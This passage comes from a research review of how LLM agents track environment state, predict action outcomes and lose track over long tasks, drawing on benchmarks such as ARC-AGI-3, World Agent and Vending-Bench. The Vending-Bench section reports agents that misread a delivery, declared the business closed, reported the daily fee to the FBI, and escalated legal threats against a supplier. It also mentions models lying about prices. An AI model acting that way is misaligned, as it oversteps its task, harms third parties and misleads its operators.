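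Erasing the tag often restores the answer, which supports the explanation. It is impractical as a fix, though, because someone must first know which removal the model is misapplying. For objects put back later, the model also has to get the order of events right.

### Why the studies differ

Tang and colleagues found no sign of the layered combination that Li and colleagues had seen, and they suspect that the explicit names are the reason. "Put the watch into Box 1" includes both the object and its destination, so the model can find the answer by searching for the right words. In contrast, "Swap hooks 2 and 3" doesn't mention a mug, and its effect depends on everything before it.

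Oh and Demberg (2026) test between these two cases in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. Their texts place one object in each of three boxes, swap the contents of two boxes without naming the objects, and ask about one of the boxes. They copied activations from a text with a different swap into the original text. This had a small effect, confined to the box in question, when done at the full stop after the swap, and a larger effect for every box when done at the last token before the answer. So the four Gemma and Llama models they studied seem to store the fact that a swap took place and apply it during retrieval. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time.

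Names in the text therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the training target probably matters too. The models of Li and colleagues had to output the full arrangement after every change, so they needed all of it at every token. A model reading about boxes doesn't need the contents of Box 4 until a question mentions that box. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since Oh and Demberg mostly used a single swap rather than a long chain of interacting changes.

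These studies disagree less than they seem to, because none of them found a transformer that passes a complete state from one change to the next in its activations. Even in the permutation models, the network built the answer at each position by merging stretches of the history, rather than by revising the last arrangement.

### When the model writes as it goes

Most current agents write some reasoning before they act, but the experiments above left this step out. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, as agents that had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a message reported that a file's lock had been switched, without specifying whether the file was now locked or unlocked. The full event history always stayed in the prompt.

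Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With reasoning before each command, this fell to about 2%, even when the harness deleted the reasoning after every turn. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate by only another half a percentage point, which could be chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning cut the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. So most of the benefit came from working out the situation afresh before each command. In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning helped more, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

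The researchers also asked the models directly whether a file was locked. They scored the answers by how often a locked file received a higher "locked" rating than an unlocked one, so guessing gives 0.5. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when the last setting written in the log was still correct and 0.28 when later switches had reversed it. The model was retrieving the written setting and failing to apply the later switches, although counting switches is one of the easier kinds of state tracking. Reasoning raised the 0.28 to 0.77, but made no difference for Qwen3.5-9B, which stayed at 0.56.

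Written reasoning can also make the process more like step-by-step updating. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning research, describes neurons in later layers that correspond to particular states and change with each written step.

Nobody has yet traced these mechanisms in the largest reasoning models while they work as agents. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested closed frontier models on long sequences of variable assignments, and none reliably handled sequences in which a variable's new value depends on old ones. These failures don't show whether the models update state step by step or work it out when it is needed. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports better-than-human tracking in naturalistic narratives, which a model could also achieve by either method.

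### What on-demand tracking means for an agent

If an agent's model works out the state each time it needs it, every decision depends on the relevant text still being in the context and on the model finding it. The coding agent that lost its own edit would have to work out the file's current contents again at each call, and it couldn't do so once compaction had removed the edit command. Compaction would also erase a state that the model had been updating step by step in its activations.

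An agent can also reach the wrong answer when the relevant text is present. Suppose it deletes `config.yaml` from a temporary folder while another `config.yaml` remains in the project. Its log then resembles the story of the two pills. No one has tested whether current agents get such cases wrong.

Compaction may be the hardest case for a model that works out state only when it is needed, because a summary has to cover the whole state at once. The model has no complete, up-to-date state to copy from, so it must work out each fact as it writes. If the summary never mentions a file, the model may never work out that file's state.

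## Can the model predict what an action will do?

An agent that knows what is on the disk still has to choose a command, and it can choose better if it knows what each command will do. An LLM can predict this by continuing a text. The harness supplies the history and a proposed action, and the LLM writes what the environment would return:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid d, h_t, a_t)$$

Here $d$ is a description of the environment, $h_t$ the interaction history, $a_t$ the proposed action and $\theta$ the LLM's weights. The LLM has to write the file's contents if the action is a command that opens a file, or the next page if the action is a click on "Buy now". It can also predict many steps ahead if the harness adds each prediction to the history.

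The formula gives the next observation, not the next state, and an action can change the state without any visible sign. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes `report.txt` while the terminal prints nothing. An LLM can correctly predict the empty output but later fail to predict the error when the agent tries to read the file.

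### Asking an existing model or training one

An existing LLM can predict what an action will do without further training. WebDreamer, a web agent by Gu and colleagues, uses a frozen LLM to describe in words what each candidate action would change, then scores the candidates using those descriptions. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a web page can take up thousands of tokens, while a typical action changes only a few elements. A description of the change is therefore much shorter than the full new page. Over short horizons, the descriptions worked about as well as full predicted pages, but they got worse faster as the agent looked further ahead. One likely reason is that they leave out the rest of the page, which the next prediction may need.

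The alternative is to train an LLM on records of what an environment returned after each action. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in five text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (science experiments), TextWorld (text adventures), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and StableToolBench (calls to online services). They trained two small open-weight models, mostly on tens of thousands of recorded runs by GPT-4o in each environment. They counted a prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the real observation and correctly indicated whether the task had succeeded.

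| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35% | 13% | 9% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67% | 49% | 44% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% | 18% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 99.9% | 99% | 71% | 79% | 49% |

Three examples raised GPT-5's score on SciWorld from 13% to 49%. Since three examples can't teach a model much science, much of what it lacked was probably the game's standard wording, so exact matching understates how well the prompted models understood the effects of actions. StableToolBench poses a more basic problem, because a model that has never seen a service's data can hardly guess what the service will return.

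In ALFWorld and SciWorld, Li and colleagues gave the trained model a full description of the starting state, including things hidden from the acting agent, such as the contents of closed drawers. Its near-perfect scores therefore measure how well it applies the rules to a known state, not how well it infers a hidden one.

Accuracy in ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld levelled off at about 20,000 recorded runs, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters could learn most of the rules. Accuracy kept improving up to about 70,000 runs in WebShop and was still improving at 160,000 samples in StableToolBench. Larger models also did clearly better in these two environments. The trained model remained reliable in ALFWorld when the researchers changed the layout or introduced new types of room, so it hadn't simply memorised its environments.

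### When predictions build on predictions

Small errors can add up when a model continues from its own predictions. To measure this, Li and colleagues let an agent complete a task inside the trained model, which supplied every observation. They then checked whether the agent's actions still worked when replayed in the real environment.

Long and colleagues later ran the same test on a frozen LLM and on their simulator, Trace2Env, in which one LLM agent plays the environment for another. The simulating agent can consult a "worldbook" of rules and examples compiled from old logs, and it keeps an explicit record of the current state. At each step it proposes an observation and a list of state changes, and a harness checks the changes before saving them. The table gives success rates, averaged over seven agents in the first four rows.

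| What supplied the observations | Environment | Acting in the real environment | Acting in the simulation | Replaying those actions for real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 62% | 58% | 59% |
| Trained Qwen2.5-7B | SciWorld | 45% | 42% | 41% |
| Trained Qwen2.5-7B | TextWorld | 99% | 100% | 92% |
| Trained Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 30% | 22% | 20% |
| Frozen LLM | ALFWorld | 93% | 97% | 3% |
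| Trace2Env | ALFWorld | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| Frozen LLM | SciWorld | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| Trace2Env | SciWorld | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

The trained model did worst in WebShop, where it had to invent search results. When the simulation began with real results, a GPT-4o agent's replay success rose from 56% of its normal rate to nearly 100%. The model was also less reliable for agents that behaved differently from the one in its training data. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, GPT-4o-mini's replays succeeded 49% as often as its real attempts when the training runs all came from GPT-4o, but 81% as often when they came from four different agents. These ratios are rough, because GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeded and an agent may succeed at different tasks in the two settings.

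Long and colleagues give an example of the simple error behind the frozen LLM's drop from 97% to 3% in ALFWorld. The agent issued a "put" command, which the real game doesn't support. The frozen LLM predicted that the object was in place, and everything it predicted afterward was consistent with that false prediction. Trace2Env correctly predicted that nothing would happen and kept the object in the agent's inventory. The agent then found the right command, "move".

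The comparison doesn't isolate the value of tracking state, because Trace2Env also had a worldbook built from 40 successful runs. Tests of single predictions across seven other environments did separate the two. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, the state-tracking harness alone raised the average score from 69.5 to 70.8 out of 100. The worldbook alone raised it to 74.4, and both together raised it to 75.9. State tracking may matter more in long simulations, because the single-prediction tests supply the real history each time.

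### Terminals and search engines

Text games have few objects and fixed rules. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, instead covers software that agents use at work, including terminals, code repositories, search engines, phones and desktops. The team trained two models on more than ten million recorded interactions. They distinguish stateless environments, such as a search engine, where the state lies only in the conversation history, from stateful ones, such as a terminal, whose own state changes with each action.

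The team tested the models by giving them real histories, mostly from agents running Claude Opus 4.6, and asking them to predict the next observation. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real output. It required exact file contents where the history determined them but allowed differences in unpredictable details, such as process numbers.

| Model | Search | Terminal | Software engineering | Average of seven domains |
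|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 58.7 |
| The same base model without this training | 30.8 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.1 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 56.6 |

In this test, general-purpose models came close to the specialised one without special training. Wording matters less here than under exact matching, and ordinary training text presumably contains plenty of terminal output.

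Search was the hardest domain for every model, although stateless environments might seem easier because they have no hidden state to track. Search results depend on what is on the web, which the conversation doesn't contain. The web's contents are part of the environment's state too, even though searching doesn't change them.

The Qwen team also used its larger model as a practice environment for agents. In tasks with office tools and databases, plain simulation hardly helped. An agent's score on one benchmark, Tool Decathlon, fell from 32.4 to 31.5, but rose to 36.1 when the simulator also received instructions on how to respond, including which errors to inject. The team concludes that simulation needs a sufficiently detailed initial state, though the injected errors may account for part of the gain.

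A simulator can be useful for training even when its predictions are false. A search agent trained entirely on an invented web raised its score on real searches from 34.0 to 50.3, while an agent trained with a live search engine scored 45.6. The invented search results withheld full answers, so the agent learned to open the pages. The gain is evidence that the invented web was good practice material, and it has little to do with accurate prediction.

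### Better predictions without new training

If a frozen LLM mainly lacks knowledge of a particular environment, the agent can collect that knowledge while it works. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, built a system called WorldEvolver that does this by changing the text the predictor receives. One step goes like this:

1. The agent drafts an action.
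2. WorldEvolver retrieves the five past actions with the most similar wording, together with what happened after each, and adds them to the predictor's context. It also adds rules learned from earlier mistakes.
3. The LLM predicts the next observation.
4. If the LLM gave its own prediction a high enough probability, the agent sees it and can change the action.
5. The agent acts, and WorldEvolver stores the real result. If the prediction was wrong, an LLM writes a rule to correct it.

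Both stores start empty. With Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model from Google, the share of exactly correct predictions rose from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% in SciWorld. Most of the gain came from the stored examples. Accuracy fell to 47.2% and 34.7% without the rules, and to 7.5% and 2.7% without the examples. Some of the gain again comes from learning the game's stock phrases, which the model can copy from the examples.

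The effect on the agent's success was much smaller. Gemma agents using ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action, solved 26.1% of tasks in ALFWorld, up from 23.9%, and 52.2% in SciWorld, up from 44.4%. GPT-5.4-mini improved in two of four settings and got worse in the other two, but all four changes could be due to chance.

Clearing the memory before each run cut prediction accuracy in SciWorld from 51.6% to 20.7%, but in a similar test of planning, clearing it before each task lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point. One reason for the small drop is that the agent had five attempts at each task and kept its memory between them. The other, Zhang and colleagues point out, is that a wrong prediction does harm only if it leads to a bad action that the agent can't correct once it sees the real result.

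### Checking before an irreversible step

That suggests predictions should be most useful when the agent cannot try again. In WebShop, buying the wrong item ends the task. Li and colleagues therefore had agents consult the trained predictor before buying. The agent bought the item only if the predictor forecast success, and otherwise kept shopping. The table shows success rates for different limits on the number of checks.

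| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

GPT-4o gained 5.5 percentage points with up to ten checks. The two strongest agents lost most of their gain when they were allowed up to 50. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the context and lead the agent to behave in ways that weren't in the predictor's training data. Chance may also play a part, since the results for GPT-4-turbo are uneven.

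These gains may not come from predicting how the shop will change. The predictor had also learned to output whether the task had succeeded, and that output determined whether the agent paid. A model trained only to judge whether an item fits the request might have helped just as much.

### Do agents look ahead when they can?

In WebShop the researchers decided when the agent should check, but Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) left the choice to the agent in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. They tested nine models that can process images on tasks such as crossing a frozen lake, pushing boxes and moving objects with a robot arm. At each step the agent could either act or try the action in an exact copy of the environment, whose predictions were always right.

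GPT-5 used the copy at least once in 21% of tasks, GPT-5-mini in 61% and Llama 4 Maverick in nearly all. Access to the copy lowered the average success rate of six models, left one unchanged and raised those of the GPT-5 models by only one or two percentage points. The success rate of Llama 4 Maverick, which used the copy most, fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring agents to simulate before acting made the results even worse, and many got stuck in loops of simulating and replanning.

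The agents' difficulty was deciding what to simulate and what to do with the result. But the set-up may exaggerate this difficulty. In the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated step counts towards the same limit as a real one, so an agent that looks ahead has fewer moves left. Simulated results also go into the same history as real ones, and the agent has to keep them apart. There were exceptions, such as GPT-5, whose success on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%. The study didn't include Claude or Gemini models, and several generations of models have appeared since.

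An agent can also predict results in its own reasoning, without a separate simulator. The Qwen team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict observations, with no practice at using tools, and then tested it as an agent. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. One task was to set up a mailing list on a server that kept rejecting messages. Before the training, the model wrongly expected that changing the mail routing would be enough, and it ran out of time. Afterwards, it predicted that the server would reject the address before consulting the routing, and it fixed the list of valid addresses instead.

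Explicit predictions in the model's reasoning were right 69.9% of the time before training and 78.3% after. The two figures may cover different situations, since each version of the model chose when to predict. The comparison also can't separate learning to predict from the general benefit of extra training. Still, Li and colleagues report a similar result from a different procedure, in which agents that learned to predict observations before they learned to act improved by 15% in SciWorld.

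### Working out the rules during play

The models discussed so far could draw on training, examples or a description of the environment. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, removes most of that help. It consists of small, unfamiliar games with no instructions, and the player must work out what each action does and what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists exploration, model formation, goal inference and planning as the abilities it tests. The score depends on how efficiently an agent uses its actions compared with people (*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, 2026).

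In the first preview of ARC-AGI-3, in 2025, leading models scored 0% and people scored 100%. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a method that did much better than the LLMs of the time by systematically tracking the states it had visited and trying the most visually promising actions first. So careful exploration was enough to make some progress without a general grasp of the rules.

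The LLMs' scores then rose quickly, partly because the models had access to more of their own history. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when the harness kept its earlier reasoning and used compaction. Without that reasoning, the model has to infer a game's rules again from the log. With both settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

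In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's Standard harness. This harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same model scored 99.9% with a different set-up called a Provider Adapter (EconoTimes, 2026). By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The accompanying competition requires entries to run offline, and its winner scored 72.56%.

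A low score on ARC-AGI-3 could come from a weakness in any of the four abilities. But a model with a near-perfect score probably learns how its actions change the game, because testing every move by trial and error would take far more actions than a person needs.

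## When does an agent lose track of the state?

An agent can correctly predict a command's effect and still fail because it is wrong about the state the command will act on. This is more likely in long tasks because the agent has more facts to track, and more of them depend on one another. It also takes more steps, each of which can go wrong. As its log grows, an important line is harder to find or has already dropped out of the context. Most benchmarks increase the number of facts, the number of steps and the length of the log together, which makes it hard to tell why an agent failed.

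### More things to track

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, varied the amount of state and the dependencies within it separately. They built three simulators that record the true state after every action:

- In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers to complete a series of subgoals.
- In GraphNav, it has to reach a room through doors that may need a key or a switch.
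- In ToolDAG, it has to call tools in a workable order, since many of them need the output of others.

*State size* is the number of things the agent has to track, such as the rooms, containers and items in StatefulPuzzle. *State dependency* is the number of conditions that must hold before the agent can take a useful step. The main grid combined sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 with dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times, with a limit of 40 steps per run.

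Unlike most LLM agents, this one kept a written description of the state. At each step, one LLM call read the description and chose an action, and another revised the description to reflect the result. A third call checked the action but couldn't change anything. The LLM therefore had to produce a full, up-to-date description after every action. It may be poorly suited to this if, like the models in the box task, it normally works out a fact only when a question requires it.

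In StatefulPuzzle, Haiku solved every task at size 5. At size 10 it solved fewer as the dependencies increased, and at sizes 20 and 40 it solved none. Size and dependency both affected its performance in GraphNav, while in ToolDAG extra dependencies lowered performance even at size 5. GPT-4o mini, an older small model from OpenAI, handled somewhat larger states but showed the same general pattern. Song and Cai also found that the number of steps and the kind of observations had significant effects, but they found no clear effect from the number of available actions.

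### Which fails first, the state or the action?

Because the agent wrote its state down, Song and Cai could compare it with the truth at every step. Write $\hat W_t$ for the agent's description at step $t$, $W^*_t$ for the true state, and $\rho$ for the agreement between them, from 0 to 1. State failure happens at the first step where the average agreement over the last $h$ steps is below one half:

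$$\tau_W = \min\left\{t : \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\rho(\hat W_{t-j}, W^*_{t-j}) < \tfrac12\right\}$$

Action failure, $\tau_A$, happens at the first action that the true state doesn't allow, such as opening a locked door without the key.

Song and Cai analysed 61 to 88 failed runs for each combination of model and environment, all from near the point where success dropped. The agent's state went wrong before its action did in 71 to 78% of these runs, and both went wrong at the same step in most of the rest. The action went wrong first in at most 3%. The state error came a median of two steps before the invalid action in every combination. For Haiku in StatefulPuzzle, average state agreement fell from 84% three steps before the first invalid action to 68%, then 51%, and finally 39% at the action itself.

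This order partly follows from the design. The LLM chose each action by reading the written state, so a badly wrong description would soon lead to an invalid action. The analysis also covers only runs with both failures, so it excludes those in which an agent tried something impossible while its description stayed mostly correct. This exaggerates the role of state errors. Still, in the runs it includes, actions usually became invalid only after the description had gone badly wrong, so better planning alone would probably not have saved many of them.

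### A sudden drop doesn't rule out accumulating errors

Song and Cai compare the drop in success to water reaching its boiling point. They call it a "phase transition" when success is high at one tested value and low at the next, and the difference is large enough. They don't claim it is a phase transition in the sense used in physics.

The drop may be more gradual than it looks, because the state size in the grid doubles at each step. A finer scan at the lowest dependency put Haiku's boundary at a size of about 14. Song and Cai chose StatefulPuzzle for their main tests because it was the only candidate that met their criteria in a pilot. One criterion was a drop of at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring levels of dependency, so the result is weak evidence of how common such drops are.

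They write that stronger models reach the boundary later, but their own estimates don't follow that order. They put the boundary at 18.9 for GPT-4o mini, 15.6 for the larger GPT-4o, 14.0 for the newer Haiku 4.5, and 9.8 for Llama-3 70B. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the boundary may partly reflect how well each one handles this format.

The main rival explanation is that small errors accumulate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out what this implies for a model that has the same chance $p$ of getting each step right and never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$. That chance falls to a given level $s$ after about

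$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. The table applies the formula to a few values of $p$.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 40 steps without a mistake | Steps until the chance falls to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 96% | 693 |
| 99% | 67% | 69 |
| 95% | 13% | 14 |
| 90% | 1% | 7 |

Accumulating errors can make success drop sharply as the load grows. If doubling the state lowered a model's accuracy from 99% to 90% per step, its chance of getting through 40 steps would fall from 67% to 1%. Song and Cai, however, argue that accumulating errors would make success decline fairly smoothly, and that a limit on how much state the model can maintain would produce a sharp drop. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how accurately the model updates its state at each size. A sharp fall in that accuracy would be much better evidence of a limit than a sharp fall in overall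 success.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant during a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that needs no planning and almost no knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to many five-letter words. At every turn the model receives one word and must add its number to a running total. If "chair" stands for −12 and the total was 30, the right reply is 18.

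All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first turn right almost every time. But when answering without reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors by turn 15. Larger models went more turns without an error, although the task hardly requires their extra knowledge. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not automatically make later turns wrong.

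As such a conversation goes on, the text gets longer and accumulates the model's own mistakes. To separate the effects of length and mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. This drop was smaller in larger models, and three very large ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell further, and it kept falling as the share of errors rose, even in the very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, which makes a wrong sum more likely after a history full of wrong sums.

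Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, however, were about equally accurate at turn 100 however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. The researchers give two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to give the right answer instead of the likely one, or the models may depend less on the past because each turn starts with fresh reasoning, without the old reasoning. In the experiment with locked log files, too, most of the benefit of reasoning came from working things out again at each step.

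Asking models to check their earlier answers worked less well. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks used up their context and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns helped Gemma 3 12B considerably. Dropping older turns is safe in this task because the last total contains everything the model needs from them, but an agent that needs a supplier's account number from two months ago can't discard its history as freely.

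Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary at once. With reasoning, and with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. A fixed-depth transformer can in principle add such a list in one pass, so the limit here too was probably what the models had learned.

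A running total is a very small state, and self-conditioning may not matter as much for agents with tools. Sinha and colleagues read annotated logs of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. Agents in the logs repeated earlier mistakes, but an agent that has run out of ideas will repeat itself too, so only the experiment with altered histories shows that the errors themselves do harm.

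### Keeping a whole world consistent

When a state has many parts, they can also become inconsistent with one another. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has LLMs run a simulated world through tools. In one example, a courier takes a card to a gate, and a guard uses it to open the gate. The story doesn't mention that the courier hands over the card, but the model has to include that step. If it only sets the gate to "open", the final state looks right even though the guard never had the card.

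The benchmark has two tracks. In the maintenance track, a story arrives in rounds and the model must make the world follow it. The *completion* score is mostly the share of required events, objects and abilities that the model put in place. The *relation* score is the share of required connections between events that hold, such as one causing another or two happening at once. In the deduction track, the model must predict which facts will change and their new values. Its score, F1, combines the share of predicted changes that are correct with the share of real changes that the model predicted.

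| Model | Completion | Relations | Predictions without feedback | Predictions with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.55 |

Every model did worse on relations than on completion. The average pass rate for causal relations fell the most as the tasks got harder, from 68% in the easiest version, which supplies all the objects and abilities, to 36% in the hardest, which supplies only a map. The harder versions also require the model to build more of the world itself, so this drop doesn't purely reflect a failure to track state. Within each version, though, both scores declined from round to round. Running DeepSeek's model in a different harness made no significant difference.

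The deduction track gives clearer evidence about length. When models had only brief descriptions of the rules and received no feedback, their F1 score fell from 0.27 near the start to 0.04 near the end. With full rules, the score was higher but still fell from 0.68 to 0.44. When models had brief descriptions but learned the true changes after each action, it fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. So the number of steps did little harm by itself as long as the models could replace their predictions with real results.

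Chen and colleagues used an LLM to judge whether events in the maintenance track had happened, so its mistakes affect the scores. Five of the eight models ran only nine cases, which the researchers chose because they separated the first three models well. The study included no Claude or GPT-6 models.

### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives agents a simple business to run for a long time. The agent starts with 500 dollars and a simulated vending machine, and pays a fee of 2 dollars a day. It finds suppliers, orders by email, and tells a sub-agent to stock the machine and set prices. A run can last 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. The model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes in external memory.

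Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

The trouble usually began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent told its sub-agent to stock the machine on the morning of that date. The goods arrived later in the day, so the sub-agent returned an error. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours or checking the storage again. Instead, in one Sonnet run, it announced that the business had closed, then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a financial crime. In a run with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the agent checked the storage once, before the goods came, then repeatedly threatened the supplier with legal action, shortening the notice each time until it was one second.

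In these cases the agent lost track of the state without forgetting anything. It had the email and the right date but treated an expected delivery as one that had already happened. The escalating messages that followed resemble self-conditioning, since each one stayed in the context for a while and made the next more likely to continue in the same way. Backlund and Petersson didn't test that explanation.

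Vending-Bench examined whether the failures came from a full context. For nine models, it compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the 30,000-token context filled up. The correlation was only 0.17, and Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full. The paper concludes that the breakdowns don't stem from memory limits.

The low correlation between when a model's context fills and when it stops selling is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because it depends on a single model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, long before its context was full on day 111, and without it the correlation is 0.81. The higher figure doesn't prove that a full context causes failure either, because an agent that does little each day takes longer both to fill its context and to run into trouble. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after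 their context was full, when the harness had begun to drop old messages, so lost text may have contributed. But their input had stopped growing by then, which counts against the idea that agents fail simply because their input keeps growing.

In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of history than with 30,000 or 10,000. This fits the finding that models use long contexts less well than short ones. However, each setting had only five runs, and the results varied widely.

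Current models rarely collapse like this. *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version from Andon Labs, where Backlund and Petersson work, covers a full year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat, deliver late or go out of business. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 15,515 dollars. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. The improvement is not due to the models alone, because the new version also has better tools for notes and reminders.

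Scores on this benchmark depend on much more than tracking state. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, but much of the gap between models' earnings and that figure could come from weak bargaining or cautious ordering. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, ranked only twelfth in November. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relays Andon Labs' account that the model treated setbacks as parts of a test and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

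Smaller errors of memory are still common. Andon Labs writes in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that "models misremember prices all the time", so it counts a false price as a lie only if the true one was in the context at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Managing several machines may also remain difficult. In *AutoVend* (2026), where agents divide stock from a shared warehouse among many sites, four of the five LLM agents did worse than a rule-based inventory program, though poor planning could be as much to blame as poor tracking.

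### Why day-long software tasks can still succeed

Frontier agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, even though Haiku 4.5 fails once it has to track about 14 things. Part of the explanation is that today's best models are far stronger than Haiku 4.5 and reason before they act. Losing track of the state is also easier to recover from in software, because the agent can reopen the files. Tests and error messages provide the kind of regular feedback that kept predictions from getting worse in the World Agent study.

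How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. In a slide reproduced by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs lists about 75 turns for a typical task on the coding benchmarks SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, 175 for hard Terminal-Bench tasks, and 2,000 for Vending-Bench 2. A programmer might spend a whole day on a change that an agent can make in a hundred steps and that requires remembering little that isn't in the code.

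Mistakes about the state may be harder to correct in other kinds of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the research organisation's standard for an employee. Such a result can have many causes besides losing track of the state, but office work does involve more facts that an agent can't check by reading a file or running a test, such as what a colleague agreed to in a meeting. If the agent doesn't write such a fact down, or writes it down wrongly, it can't correct the mistake by looking again.

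## Does an agent correct itself when its record is out of date or wrong?

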